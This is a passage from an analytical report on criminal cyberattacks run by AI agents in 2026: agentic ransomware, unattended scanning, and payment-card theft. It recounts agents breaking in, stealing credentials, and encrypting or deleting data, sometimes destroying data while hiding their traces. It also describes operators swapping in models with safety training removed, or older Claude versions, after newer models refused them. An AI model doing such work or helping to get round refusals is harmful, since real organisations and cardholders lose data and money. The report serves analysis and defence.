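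The FortiGate attacker got stuck on custom attack code. An agent can read an error message, change its code and try again, whereas a person following a written plan has to diagnose the failure themselves. This is probably a large part of why the OALABS attacker, who was apparently no more skilled, could get past technical obstacles that stopped the FortiGate attacker. The comparison is rough, because the two had different targets and Amazon does not name the models used in the FortiGate case. But it suggests that an agent that can act and respond to the results makes up for more missing skill than good advice does.

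None of the three cases shows AI getting a beginner past strong defences. The FortiGate attacker moved on from well-defended targets, and OALABS did not report how well protected the 14 companies in its case were. This is not necessarily a fixed limit. OALABS noted that its attacker's models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, were already at least one generation behind the frontier when it published. Sonnet 4.5 was also less capable than Anthropic's best model at the time of Gambit's report.

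Experts have access to the same models, so AI may raise everyone's ability without closing the gap between them. Cisco's security research group, Talos, collected prompt logs that attackers had left on machines running AI assistants, and found that some had used AI to write very sophisticated malicious code. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers in the study had all levels of skill and mostly used closed models rather than open-weight ones. This is a broader benefit than Hughes and colleagues found in their forum study, but Talos studied only people already using AI, so its logs can't be used to estimate how many criminals gain nothing from it.

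Whether agents replace skill or save time matters less for organisations with weak defences, because a careless attacker with an agent can do them as much harm as an expert who works a little faster. Amazon's main advice after the FortiGate campaign was to take management pages off the internet, replace weak passwords and require multi-factor authentication. Any of these measures would hinder an attacker who relies on easy targets.

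## Attacks run largely unattended: JadePuffer, the DeepSeek campaign and BOSSAI

The attackers who hacked with coding assistants in early 2026 mostly stayed at the keyboard, even if they typed little. From July onwards, investigators described operators who left much more to the software. One pointed an agent at a database and let it carry out a ransomware attack. Another let an agent pick its own targets, and a third ran twelve agents against hundreds of organisations in eleven countries. The investigators described all three attacks as autonomous, but each operator had delegated a different part of the work.

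### JadePuffer, from break-in to ransom note

On 1 July 2026, the cloud security company Sysdig disclosed an extortion attack by an operator it named JadePuffer. Michael Clark, who directs Sysdig's threat research, presents the attack in *JADEPUFFER* (2026) as the first documented case of "agentic ransomware", his term for an extortion attack that a language model drives from start to finish.

The agent first used an old, publicly known flaw to break into an internet-facing server that ran a popular tool for building AI applications. It then searched the server for passwords and access keys, including keys to AI services, cloud accounts and cryptocurrency wallets, and copied the tool's own database. Next it looked for other machines on the internal network and opened a file store that still had its default password. It also made the server contact the operator's machine every 30 minutes to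 maintain the operator's access.

The real target was a separate database server. The agent logged in as administrator with a password it already had. It took over a service that stores settings for an organisation's other programs, and created an administrator account for itself. It spent about eight minutes testing whether it could break out of the database into the underlying machine, though Clark does not report that it succeeded. Then it encrypted the stored settings, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. Finally it moved on to deleting whole databases, and its code included comments about which ones offered the best return.

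### How Sysdig inferred that no one was steering

Clark argues that the attacker was an autonomous agent, mainly because of the style and speed of its commands. They were full of plain-language comments explaining the purpose of each step, which models routinely add but people rarely write in code they will use once. The agent also recovered quickly from its errors. When its new administrator account failed to log in, it took 31 seconds to send a 15-line correction that addressed the actual cause, and it logged in 11 seconds later. It sent more than 600 distinct commands in what Clark calls a compressed window.

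The agent also found ordinary written text that somebody had planted on the target, and acted in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text. This happened again in sessions weeks apart.

The Bitcoin address in the ransom note, which Clark lists as further evidence, is inconclusive. It matches a standard example in Bitcoin's documentation, so a model could have reproduced it from its training data, but it also belongs to a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin over the years. Clark can't tell whether the model produced the address by mistake or the operator controls the wallet.

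The remarks in the code and the response to the planted text are good evidence that a model wrote the commands and read the results. They do not rule out that a person told the model what to do next, as the Aur0ra operator did with Cursor. The speed is better evidence against that, because nobody could read an error message, find its cause and write 15 lines of working code in 31 seconds, although a person could approve a correction in that time. Sysdig saw the commands arrive but could not see the operator's instructions. Its case is therefore strongest for the technical steps it timed and weaker for the decision to go from locking data to deleting it, which a person could have ordered in one line.

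The planted text suggests that the AI-tool server was a decoy. Clark does not call it one, but he mentions that a file the agent stole was saved "inside the jail", where Sysdig logged it. A decoy would explain how Sysdig captured so much detail, but it would also mean that Sysdig knew the victim's database server only from the traffic the agent sent through the decoy. Sysdig has not named the victim, and no account from the victim is public.

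### Why payment could not have restored the data

The agent encrypted 1,342 settings records, according to a revised ransom note that it left two minutes after the original. It had generated a random key and displayed it once, but did not save it or send it out. Clark concludes that the victim could not have recovered the settings even by paying. A copy of the key may have survived in the agent's session record, since the agent could evidently read the output of other commands, but Sysdig could not see any such record.

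Even a surviving key could not have restored the databases that the agent deleted. A comment in its code described their contents as already backed up on another server, but Clark found no evidence of a backup. According to the ransom note, the attack had encrypted customer data, but the encryption commands that Clark published apply only to the settings. Unless the victim had its own backups, most of the data the agent touched was probably unrecoverable.

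### The argument over "first"

Clark opens the report by observing that ransomware has always had a human at the keyboard, or at least writing the script. In a later CyberScoop interview, quoted in HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin*, Clark said that a person had chosen the victim and set up the servers behind the operation. Someone had also obtained the database password in an earlier break-in and given it to the agent. Clark was correcting coverage that had gone further than the report and described an attack without any human oversight. The original report had described the password's origin as unknown.

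The password matters more than the servers because an administrator's password for the victim's database is most of what an attacker needs to destroy it, and the agent did not have to find one. HSToday's article argues that none of this contradicts Sysdig's claim, which was about the technical execution. That is fair only if "end to end" means from the moment the agent started work, rather than the whole crime.

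Analysts at the security company Expel were less impressed. *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) quotes Expel's Aaron Walton, who complained that second-hand reports were applying the operator's name to the agent and overlooking the person. Walton thought this person looked like an amateur because they had let the agent encrypt a system without keeping the key and had not provided their own payment address. The criticism about the address depends on a particular answer to the question Clark left open, but the lost key is enough to support Walton's point.

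Muncaster (2026), in *Researchers Claim First Fully Agentic Ransomware*, attributes the word "first" to Sysdig and links to an earlier story about the first reported AI-powered ransomware. Vendors had announced so many "firsts" in 2025 that readers had reason to be wary. The word seems defensible here in a narrow sense, because neither Muncaster nor Expel's analysts point to an earlier attack in which an agent did all the technical work of locking a real victim's data. "Ransomware" is arguably the more doubtful term, because an attack that leaves the criminal with nothing to sell back is closer to destruction.

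ZeroFox, a threat intelligence company, expected this problem to recur because it judged that autonomous agents were producing unreliable attack code, which was likely to lead to broken extortion demands. It had not yet seen anyone selling packaged kits for such attacks, and it predicted that the next case would come from an unknown or low-reputation group. That prediction is plausible, since an established gang needs victims to believe that paying will get their data back.

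JadePuffer's operator returned to the same server soon after Sysdig's disclosure with a purpose-built ransomware program. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER evolves*, links the two attacks through the contact address in their ransom notes. The new program targeted about 180 types of file, including trained AI models, which Clark estimates would cost $75,000 to $500,000 each to rebuild. It also handled its encryption keys conventionally, so the operator could presumably have unlocked a paying victim's files. Clark does not identify any organisation that lost a model to it.

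The agent still improvised in this second attack. After an attempt to deliver the ransomware failed, it wrote and revised half a dozen scripts in under six minutes to get past the barrier between the AI tool and the rest of the machine. But the ransomware was a finished program prepared beforehand, with a companion tool for making keys. The operator had apparently responded to the first attack's failings by leaving the agent less to improvise.

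### The DeepSeek agent and its operator

In July, Unit 42 reported a case in which the agent exposed its own session records. These records show the operator's side of the attack, which Sysdig could not see in its case. The operator, a Chinese speaker in Zhuhai, southern China, ran DeepSeek's model inside Hermes, a freely available harness that was also used in the card thefts of autumn 2026, and gave the agent orders through the messaging app Telegram.

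The operator had some technical experience. They claimed to be a security researcher and maintained a program that gathered news of serious software flaws from 17 sources, used DeepSeek to pick out the ones an attacker could exploit, and sent alerts through Telegram.

In the recovered session, dated 7 May 2026, the agent started with one product. It found 84 installations on the internet and identified one as vulnerable, but that system's settings blocked the attack. The agent then judged the product a poor prospect and compared ten families of software by number of installations, severity of known flaws and level of interest in the published attack code.

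The agent chose a workflow tool with 647,017 visible installations, of which 25,209 were in China. It sampled about 100 of the Chinese systems and checked roughly 40. Most did not respond, but three were running vulnerable versions. The agent reread the attack code only after finding these, and noticed that the attack required a page anyone could use without logging in. It tried more than 50 other systems and found no such page on any of them, and the recovered record ends there.

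Unit 42 writes that the agent took minutes to do targeting analysis that would have taken hundreds of hours by hand. That estimate looks far too high for the work it describes, since ordinary scanning programs routinely check the versions of 40 systems. More unusually, after its first failure the agent gave up on one product, researched the alternatives and started on another, apparently unprompted. A conventional attack script would have stopped or kept trying the same thing.

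### What the figure of 460 counts

Unit 42 also reports that the operator attacked more than 460 targets, a figure that counts attempts made both by the agent and by hand. The only confirmed successes are the 14 that the operator achieved by hand, about 3% of the total.

Even the 3% is uncertain, because the operator had deleted a file that listed an unknown number of further systems for a batch attack, so there may have been more attempts and more successes. Unit 42 does not divide the 460 between the agent and the operator, and the attempts it itemises add up to far fewer. The total is a fair indication of how busy the operator was, but we can learn very little about the agent from it.

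The manual attacks were conventional. The operator searched for exposed systems, scanned them with custom programs and attacked them directly. They also tried to take control of nine web servers and three remote-access systems, with no confirmed success. They spent several days attacking a Malaysian government body, returning through a service that hid where the traffic came from. Meanwhile, the agent was working through Chinese systems more or less indiscriminately, so the operator seems to have chosen to attack the target they cared about by hand.

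The agent and the operator were attacking different products, so the comparison doesn't show that a person succeeded where AI failed on the same task. The settings that stopped the agent would have blocked the same attack by hand. The operator's manual attacks may also have involved AI, since the operator had made limited use of Western coding tools, possibly to prepare some of them. The comparison does support the conclusion that the operator was better at finding something that would work. The agent tried one afternoon's worth of ideas at most, while the operator could draw on a much wider collection of attacks.

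### BOSSAI's twelve agents

In November, the security company Acronis reported on a more elaborate system, again after finding the operator's server. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes twelve agents with separate but sometimes overlapping roles. Some built and maintained the infrastructure, while others looked for weaknesses and attacked. The agents used freely available penetration-testing platforms. The server held more than 90,000 files, including the agents' conversations, the operator's command history and victims' data.

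The operator split the work between models as well as between agents. Commercial models helped build the system but mostly refused to attack anything, so the attacking agents ran on local models with their safety training removed. These models were less capable and short of computing power. They made frequent mistakes and generated more material than one person could easily read.

*Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the agents could not communicate with each other, so the operator copied one agent's output and pasted it into another by hand. Acronis calls the system a mesh of agents working together, which overstates how connected they were.

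Out of hundreds of targets in eleven countries, the agents breached or collected data from about ten organisations, all in Taiwan, Mexico and Thailand. In Thailand, the agents selected 489 possible targets at 45 institutions and took data from three universities. In Taiwan, they took account data from a lending firm, but the most serious results came from the emergency services.

There the agents obtained dispatch records covering seven districts of Taipei, including the time, street and type of response for incidents. They got into a dispatch technology supplier's database, which still used a default password. They also found a fire department platform that showed any visitor patthe data from 2018, including heart readings and video from ambulances.

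Their attempts on four other emergency-service targets produced no confirmed access. At the national disaster-response centre, a scanning tool reported a critical flaw that did not exist. Acronis's summary also lists medical data among the stolen material, but, as The Hacker News noted, Acronis's detailed account of the patient platform establishes only that the data was exposed.

The operator had told the agents not to ask questions, so when they judged a Honduran military base to be outside their task, they passed over it without asking. Acronis regards the base as a lucrative target lost through excessive autonomy. It is impossible to know whether the base would have yielded anything, but an operator who was watching could have decided whether to pursue it.

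### The funeral trade and the question of motive

When Acronis published its findings on 4 November, it could not identify any goal beyond breaking into as many organisations as possible, presumably for money. Less than two weeks later, Taiwanese investigators gave a much more specific motive for the attacks on emergency services.

詹 (2026) reports in *非法殯葬業者勾結駭客 AI入侵消防系統截聽救護通訊*, for Taiwan's public broadcaster, that prosecutors allege a man began conspiring with three hackers in April to steal live dispatch data and sell it to funeral businesses. The valuable calls were those for people whose hearts had stopped before they reached hospital, because a funeral business that learned of one could reach the family before its competitors.

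The case came to light after police attended a dispute in September between a bereaved family and an unregistered undertaker, who had allegedly pretended that a public authority had sent him. Prosecutors traced the case from that dispute to the alleged hackers. A court has ordered three of the four accused held in custody, and the fourth, one of the alleged hackers, is on bail. The allegations have not yet gone to trial.

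In *駭客入侵消防救護系統！賣OHCA資訊協助殯葬業搶大體 桃園消防局：已調整安全機制*, 張 (2026) explicitly links the case to Acronis's findings. Taiwan's Investigation Bureau named the attack system BOSSAI and said the three hackers had built it on rented servers abroad. Its officers carried out searches in Hualien, Kaohsiung and Taoyuan on 12 and 13 November. Acronis had placed the operator in Hualien City.

The two accounts do not fully match, because Acronis was highly confident that it was dealing with one person rather than a group. One member of the group may have run the server that Acronis found while the others had different jobs, but neither side has confirmed this.

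The targets differ too. Prosecutors allege break-ins at the National Fire Agency and the Taoyuan fire department. The main set of stolen dispatch records that Acronis found came from Taipei, and it found no confirmed access through the national agency's login portal. The Taipei records were case records that did not track ambulances live, whereas the alleged business depended on speed. The group may have had access that Acronis did not see.

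The man accused of organising the scheme also bought radios programmed with the fire service's frequencies and listened to ambulance traffic directly, according to 詹. There are no public figures for how much the group earned, or for how much of what it sold came from the agents.

There was a market for this information before the agents existed. Focus Taiwan reported in 2025 that investigators had accused a former private ambulance driver of tapping Kaohsiung's dispatch systems for more than four years, and that four funeral businesses were under investigation. AI may have made the crime easier to attempt in several cities at once. Demand from funeral businesses cannot explain the attacks on Thai universities or a lending firm, for which Acronis's guess about money is still the best explanation available.

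BOSSAI appears to be unconnected to another incident in Taiwan that summer, a July attack that the Ministry of Digital Affairs attributed to overseas hackers (Focus Taiwan, *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites*).

### What "autonomous" meant in each case

JadePuffer's agent probably reached the fourth step of the scale, unattended operation, in its attack on the database. A person chose the victim and supplied the password, and the agent apparently did everything from there to the ransom note. Nobody seems to have checked whether the result was useful for extortion.

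The DeepSeek agent had more freedom than JadePuffer's, because it also chose which software to attack and which systems to try. The recovered session indicates that it too ran unattended, but the campaign as a whole did not, and all its confirmed victims came from the operator's own efforts. Despite its extra freedom, the agent never broke in. It had to find its own way in, whereas JadePuffer's agent had been given a working password for its main target.

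BOSSAI's agents worked alone for long stretches and were instructed not to disturb the operator. The system as a whole was less independent than its individual agents, because no agent could use another's findings until the operator passed them on. This places BOSSAI on the third step, action between decisions. A year earlier, GTG-1002's harness had passed findings between instances of Claude automatically, so BOSSAI was less autonomous in this respect, despite its twelve agents.

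## Card theft from online shops and payment firms in autumn 2026

In September 2026, Gambit Security disclosed a campaign that was better organised than BOSSAI. Its operator ran three freely available harnesses, used the results of one to start the next, and took more than 600,000 card records from two companies. Gambit's report prompted an investigation by the security company NorForge, which disclosed related activity in October. Another security company, SOCRadar, did so at the end of November. All three investigations found the same harness, Cairn, but it is much less certain that the same criminals were involved.

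A thief can get card details from an online business in two main ways. If a shop or payment firm stores its customers' card details, an intruder who reaches the database can copy them all at once. An intruder can also plant a skimmer, a small script on the payment page that copies each customer's details as the customer types them. A skimmer makes the thief money only while nobody notices it, so a thief who uses one has good reason to keep the shop running normally.

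### Three harnesses with separate jobs

Sela, who directs threat intelligence at Gambit, reconstructed the campaign from the operator's staging server, a machine where an attacker keeps tools and stolen data. The attacks had begun by July 2026 and were continuing when Gambit published its findings on 22 September.

The operator searched for weaknesses with Strix, an open-source penetration-testing tool that examines a system and reports the flaws it finds. Between 23 and 31 August the operator ran it 146 times against 138 hosts. The runs totalled 633 hours of scanning in 195 hours of clock time, so they averaged a little over four hours each, and about three were usually running at once. The operator used some of the resulting reports as starting points for attacks with Cairn.

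Cairn carried out the break-ins. The operator gave it a company's web domain and a goal, such as administrator access, and it worked for hours until it reached the goal, ran out of time or the operator stopped it. It chose its route into each company as it went along, so its methods mostly differed between victims. Investigators often link break-ins to a single culprit by their shared methods, and agents that vary their methods will make this harder.

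The operator used Hermes, a harness that the operator in Zhuhai had also used, to launch break-ins, steer them and decide what to do once an agent was inside a company. Hermes suits this work because it keeps a memory between sessions, can search old sessions and can run tasks on a schedule. It also stores "skills", written procedures that the agent can consult and revise. The operator's copy held 121 of these, 78 of them for attacks, so some of the know-how behind the campaign was stored in the harness and could be reused against other targets.

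Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* that the attacks used Claude and two Chinese model families, DeepSeek and GLM. Strix and Cairn used the Chinese models. Hermes used an older version of Claude because newer versions had refused the operator's requests.

### What was left for the operator to do

The operator typed 1,951 short instructions in Chinese over 260 Hermes sessions, an average of 7.5 per session. The operator usually used them to launch an attack, set a general next step or tell the agent what to do with access it had gained. Some concerned matters of judgement, such as whether a weakness was worth pursuing or whether planted code would attract attention.

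Sela describes the campaign as almost entirely unattended, but the operators gave a few instructions per target, about as much direction as GTG-1002's operators gave. By that comparison, the work done through Hermes was autonomous only between human decisions. Strix and Cairn come closer to running unattended, since each could work for hours once given a target and a goal.

If the operator spent three minutes on each instruction, including reading the agent's previous answer, the total would be nearly 100 hours. That is little for a campaign against hundreds of companies, but it means the operator was regularly involved. They probably spent most of this time on the minority of targets where the agent had already found something.

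### Stolen cards and destroyed data

Gambit counted at least 27 companies that the operator compromised between 10 and 15 September, and at least tens of others since July. When the agents got in, they usually took less than a day and often only a few hours. The 27 companies equal about a quarter of the 105 Cairn projects that the operator started in those six days, but the true success rate may be different. The 57 projects that disappeared before anyone could analyse them may have included more successes, and the operator may have started more than one project for some companies.

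The break-ins in the count also vary widely in seriousness. Sela reports "some level of access" to the assets of a Fortune 500 hospitality company, a major US airline, a large distributor of industrial supplies and an online fashion retailer. That could mean access to a minor website or to a customer database.

The 600,000 or more cards Gambit counted were all unexpired. According to InternetUA's *Хакер за допомогою ШІ-агентів викрав дані понад 600 тисяч банківських карток* (2026), about 488,000 of the records belonged to American cardholders. All these cards came from just two companies, so the known haul from the operator's other targets is small by comparison. Searching this widely can still make sense for a thief, because one or two badly protected card databases can make up for many failed attempts.

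Gambit also found skimmers on the websites of five companies. Three days later, InternetUA reported 19 confirmed websites and more than 100 others that researchers linked to the campaign. Both figures may be right, because one company can own several websites and Gambit had called its report interim. Gambit lists the skimmers separately from the 600,000 cards, so any cards they captured are probably additional.

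In at least one case, the agent destroyed the victim's data while removing the traces of its intrusion. The number of cases is unclear because the summary of Gambit's report mentions one, while the text says this happened in some of the breaches. Sela found standing instructions for removing traces in the operator's playbook and warned that following them could disrupt a company's business.

The operator had nothing obvious to gain from the data loss. A card thief wants the shop to keep taking orders, and a sudden loss of data makes the owner start investigating. The agent, told to remove its traces, probably misjudged which files were its own. The operator gave some clean-up orders by hand, but nobody seems to have tested the automatic routine before it did damage. Because the same playbook applied to many targets, the mistake could easily have happened again.

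As in the JadePuffer attack, the victim's best protection was a backup that the intruder could not reach. Gambit's case shows that companies may also need backups against a thief who makes no demands, although they tend to think of them as a defence against extortion.

### Cairn panels left open to the internet

Gambit's report prompted Snorre Fagerland, principal threat researcher at NorForge, to search for other operators' control panels. Operators control many of these harnesses through web pages that an internet scan can find. Most required a login, but Cairn's were often open, and new ones kept appearing as the scans continued.

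An open panel lists the operator's targets, the weaknesses the agents have found, any passwords or access keys they have collected, and whether each break-in succeeded. One task included full access to the server where the attacker kept stolen data. Anyone else who found the panels could have used this information to attack the victims too. Snorre therefore removed the identifying details from the published examples and withheld the panels' addresses until someone could take them down.

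Snorre grouped much of the activity on the 20 or more suspicious panels into a handful of clusters by language, instructions and targets. The largest, labelled AIA0001, had 14 panels with more than 1,100 attack projects. Its operators worked in Chinese and mainly attacked organisations in the United States, Japan and Australia. NorForge has high confidence that the cluster's purpose is malicious, but this does not mean that NorForge knows who is behind it or whether it is one person.

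The cluster's goal seemed to be lasting access to shops and payment systems that it could make money from later. It also appeared to feed targets to its panels automatically, after software had checked that each was a working shop. AIA0001 had apparently automated a job that Gambit's operator still did by hand, launching many attacks by typing to Hermes.

Reuters' *How one hacker broke into more than 100 company websites using AI* (2026) describes what seems to be the same cluster, though it refers to a single Chinese-speaking hacker. Forlini described the same case, in which the agents got into about one in 12 of 1,200 websites. The instructions on preferred methods were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long.

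Successful break-ins typically took around 23 hours. The agents tried about 1,200 sites in roughly three weeks, so if failed attempts took as long, more than 50 attacks would have been running at once on average. The real number was probably lower because some failures would have ended early, but it was still too high for anyone to follow the attacks closely. This makes it a clearer example of unattended operation than Gambit's case.

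The agents' persistence impressed Snorre. In one case they found no weakness in a large company's main public application, so they looked for other systems connected with the company. After hours of trial and error, they reported getting into one. An ordinary scanning program would have recorded the first failure and moved on to the next company. The success, like many of the results on these panels, is the agents' own claim.

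### The victims' replies

NorForge did not name any victims. Reuters independently examined the hacker's Cairn activity and identified victims including the farm equipment maker Deere, the home appliance company SharkNinja and the engine manufacturer Cummins.

Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a reprint of the Reuters story, includes the companies' replies. Deere said it had taken "necessary remediation actions" and had "no indication that sensitive information was accessed". SharkNinja said it had contained the threat and that the intruder had reached a standalone site that held only product support information. Cummins said it was investigating a possible attack on a website that an outside vendor ran for it. Two smaller businesses also acknowledged break-ins, and the others did not return messages.

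These replies are useful evidence that the panels recorded real break-ins. Two of the three large companies acknowledged an incident, and Cummins did not deny one. But five replies cannot confirm a list of more than 100. They also suggest that the famous names make the campaign sound more damaging than it was, because the attackers reached a support site and a vendor's website, not the systems that run a manufacturer's business.

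Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker had taken. Deere said it had no indication of access to sensitive information, but that depends on what its records would show and does not establish that nobody saw any. The cluster also appeared to plan to profit later, so a company that had lost nothing by October may still have had an intruder who could return or sell the access.

AIA0001 was the most active user of the open panels but not the only one. In *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations*, Arghire (2026) counts at least three attackers who abused Cairn to steal money or keep access to systems. Claims Journal reports that one other hacker on the open panels had stolen a large collection of card data and another had tried to get agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange.

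### The author of Cairn responds

Cairn's author, who uses the name le1xia0 online, acknowledged a message from Reuters but did not immediately answer its questions. The author had written on X that Cairn "was not designed for hacking attacks" and that they did not intend it to be used harmfully, according to Claims Journal, which quotes the post.

This fits NorForge's description of Cairn as a general problem-solving engine. Strix is openly a penetration-testing tool, so its developers could not make the same defence, though they could point out that authorised testers need such tools.

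The author's intention makes little practical difference to the criminals, because anyone who already has a copy of open-source software can keep using it whatever its author later decides, and the author has no customer accounts to close. Changes to future versions could still have some effect. If Cairn required a password on every panel, legitimate testers would be less likely to expose their clients' weaknesses, but researchers would also lose the access to criminal panels that made NorForge's investigation possible.

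### Payment firms in November

Online shops usually rely on a payment processor or gateway, a company that passes card details to the banks. One processor may serve many shops, so a thief who gets into its database can steal card details from customers of all of them. The operator in SOCRadar's case seems to have planned with this in mind.

According to ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026), the operator first screened the websites of 188 merchants in lines of business that the payments industry treats as high-risk. The purpose was to find out which payment firms received their customers' full card details. Between 17 and 25 November, the operator then ran Strix 28 times against 26 payment and affiliate providers. (An affiliate provider arranges for other websites to advertise a merchant's products.)

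Each run began with a single instruction. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Payment Cards From Three Payment Processors*, reports that Strix made more than 40,000 tool calls during the campaign, or roughly 1,400 per run. It logged 105 weaknesses, including three critical and 13 high-severity ones.

SOCRadar found 737,793 different card numbers from three processors on the operator's server. Most came from a Spanish payment platform, where the attackers took 3.46 million payment records containing 545,165 card numbers. A British gateway lost 527,478 sales records with 191,123 card numbers, as well as 189,361 email addresses. The small remainder came from the third victim, which ThreatRoundup describes as a Russia-facing payment aggregator.

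The headline figure overstates how many cards a thief could use. SOCRadar checked that the card numbers had a valid structure, which does not show that the accounts were still open. Only 400,250 of the cards had not expired, and 184,965 came with the security code that many online shops ask for. The theft that Gambit reported in September involved fewer cards in total but about 50% more unexpired ones.

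ThreatRoundup lists five more organisations with confirmed exposure, including a British online pharmacy, a Polish cryptocurrency payment processor and a Vietnamese affiliate network. The attackers also gained control of a machine at a fourth payment processor, where SOCRadar found no sign of card data. In all, they took just over four million records from five organisations.

The operator also generated about 130 million combinations of usernames and passwords to try on payment and betting sites, but the surviving logs contain no successful login. This much older kind of automation did worse in this campaign than the agents, although the comparison is loose because the logs may be incomplete and the two methods had different targets.

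The operator had arranged the stolen cards in a format that criminal card shops use, which suggests a plan to sell them. SOCRadar had not seen them offered for sale.

### How sure SOCRadar was

SOCRadar has medium confidence that Cairn's agents carried out the large-scale card theft. It also has medium confidence in its account of the operator's role and motive, and low confidence about the operator's identity. In intelligence work, medium confidence usually means that an explanation is plausible and supported by credible evidence, but that evidence is incomplete or lacks independent support.

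Strix's role is better documented than Cairn's because the server held Strix's logs. For Cairn, SOCRadar had 362 related files covering 160 numbered tasks. The stolen data went to a second server, which ThreatFox, a public database of malicious infrastructure, had flagged as a Cairn control server. This is good evidence that the operator used Cairn, but it is less clear whether the agents did all the copying or a person ran some of the commands.

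Several headlines left out this doubt. ThreatRoundup and Faisal both state in their titles that AI agents stole the cards. Paganini's title more carefully places the cards on a server "linked to AI-assisted attacks", which would still be correct if a person had done most of the copying.

SOCRadar's findings also come entirely from material on the operator's server. Faisal explains that its researchers did not contact any system belonging to a victim or to the attacker. They could count and check the stolen card numbers, so the total is fairly certain. Without the victims' records, it is harder to confirm how the attackers got in and how much of the work they left to the software.

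### Whether the campaigns are related

The campaigns that Gambit and NorForge described have the most in common. In both, Chinese-speaking operators attacked online shops with Cairn, using DeepSeek and Claude. The dates are also consistent with a single operator who lost a server, set up new ones and carried on. Gambit published on 22 September, and on 25 September InternetUA reported that Cloudflare had seen the operator still creating new servers. AIA0001's agents started attacking shops the same day.

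These similarities make a connection plausible but don't prove it, because each can be explained without one. Cairn is free, and its author's post and NorForge's panels show that it was already in wide use. DeepSeek's models are a common choice among people who want cheap models, and many criminals speak Chinese. The methods also differed. AIA0001 fed its panels automatically, whereas Gambit's operator typed many of the orders, but the same operator could have improved the process in a few days.

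The case for including SOCRadar's operator is weaker. Strix and Cairn divided the work as they had in September, with one searching and the other apparently breaking in and taking data. The operator also paid for DeepSeek's models through the same router and had the same interest in payment cards. But Gambit had publicly described this combination of tools two months earlier, so anyone who read its report could have copied it.

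The targets had also changed, from shops to the payment firms behind them. The same group may have moved on after learning where the most cards were, or a different thief may have been responsible. AIA0001 and the operator SOCRadar described rented servers from different hosting companies, but this is weak evidence that they were separate because criminals change hosts often. ThreatRoundup notes that SOCRadar did not attribute the theft to any publicly tracked group, although AIA0001 had been public for six weeks by then.

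The servers contained login keys and custom programs that each operator had made or adapted. If any of these matched between two servers, that would be much stronger evidence of a common operator than a shared free tool. Investigators could also look for the same stolen records in more than one place. Until someone publishes such a match, the safest reading is that these were separate campaigns that used a common set of tools, though the first two may have had the same operator.

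### Efforts to shut the operators down

Gambit contacted many of the affected organisations and tried to get the operator's servers taken offline. It worked with the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet and warns network owners about problems, and with Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites. Sela also credits the researcher Daniel Gordon and other partners with helping to notify victims and remove infrastructure.

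These efforts achieved less because the operator set up new servers. Anyone with the money and patience can replace a server that is shut down by renting another in minutes and downloading the three harnesses again. In a takedown, the operator loses whatever they failed to back up, which may include the agents' memory and the procedures built up over earlier attacks. A takedown can also interrupt attacks in progress, which gives victims time to repair their systems.

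Notifying victims has more lasting effects. A shop that learns about a skimmer can remove it, and some of the skimmers Gambit found were still in place when it published. SOCRadar notified the organisations in its case and offered card issuers the details they needed to replace stolen cards. Once a card is replaced, its stolen details are worth little, even if nobody finds the thief. Cardholders may not know they are at risk, because the break-in happened at a payment company they had probably never heard of.

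Researchers also have to choose when to publish, because publicity warns other potential victims but also gives operators a reason to password-protect their panels or delete their records. NorForge released its report while some of the panels were still online, without giving their addresses.

Shadowserver has since begun daily scans for openly accessible copies of 15 AI attack frameworks, as it announced on 25 November in *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026). Regular scanning should find careless operators sooner than occasional searches by individual researchers. But someone still has to check whether each exposed copy belongs to a criminal or a legitimate tester.

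## How the campaigns are organised, and how common they are

Most of the operators described so far supplied the targets and a short goal, left much of the technical work to agents, and came back to whatever looked valuable. Such intrusions are still a small part of AI-assisted crime, but their share seems to have grown quickly in the second half of 2026.

### Eleven campaigns compared

The autonomy column in the table uses the four-step scale set out earlier: advice (1), step-by-step direction (2), action between decisions (3) and unattended operation (4).

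| Campaign and date | Operators | Targets tried | Confirmed breaches | Models | Autonomy | What people still did | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, disclosed Aug 2025 | One | Unknown | At least 17 organisations potentially affected | Claude | 2–3 | Set goals and priorities, directed break-ins | Developer's account records |
| GTG-1002 espionage, Sept 2025 | State group of unknown size | About 30 | "A handful" | Claude | 3 | Chose targets, approved key steps | Developer's account records |
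| FortiGate, Jan–Feb 2026 | One or a few | Unknown | More than 600 devices | Two commercial services | 1 | Carried out the attacks | Attacker's tools and notes |
| OALABS case, from Feb 2026 | Apparently one | Unknown | At least 14 companies | Claude, GPT-5.2-Codex | 3 | Named targets, asked how to profit | Session logs from a hijacked server |
| Aur0ra, Apr–July 2026 | Probably one | 10 with Cursor | At least 7 of those 10; at least 20 in all | Claude | 2 | Got in first, ordered each move | Open server, one traced payment |
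| Zhuhai operator, May 2026 | One | More than 460, by agent and by hand | 14, all by hand | DeepSeek | 4 in the agent's session | Made every successful attack | Exposed session records |
| JadePuffer, disclosed July 2026 | Unknown | One known victim | 1 | Unknown | 4 | Chose the victim, supplied a password | Recorded traffic |
| Gambit card thefts, July–Sept 2026 | Possibly one | Hundreds | At least 27 in six days, tens more earlier | Claude, DeepSeek, GLM | 3–4 | Launched attacks, followed up successes | Staging server, checks on victims' sites |
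| AIA0001, from Sept 2026 | Possibly one | About 1,200 websites | About 100 | DeepSeek, Claude | 4 | Set the goal and preferred methods | Open panels, a few victims' replies |
| BOSSAI, disclosed Nov 2026 | One or three | Hundreds | About 10 | Local models without safety training | 3 | Carried findings between agents | Open server, untested criminal allegations |
| Payment firms, Nov 2026 | Unknown | 26 providers | 5 organisations lost records | DeepSeek | 4 for scanning, unclear for theft | Screened merchants, started each run | Files on the operator's server |

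Some breach counts are more reliable than others. SOCRadar could count the stolen card numbers in the payment case, but the evidence for most of AIA0001's hundred or so break-ins is the agents' own claims. Investigators also counted different things, including devices, websites and companies.

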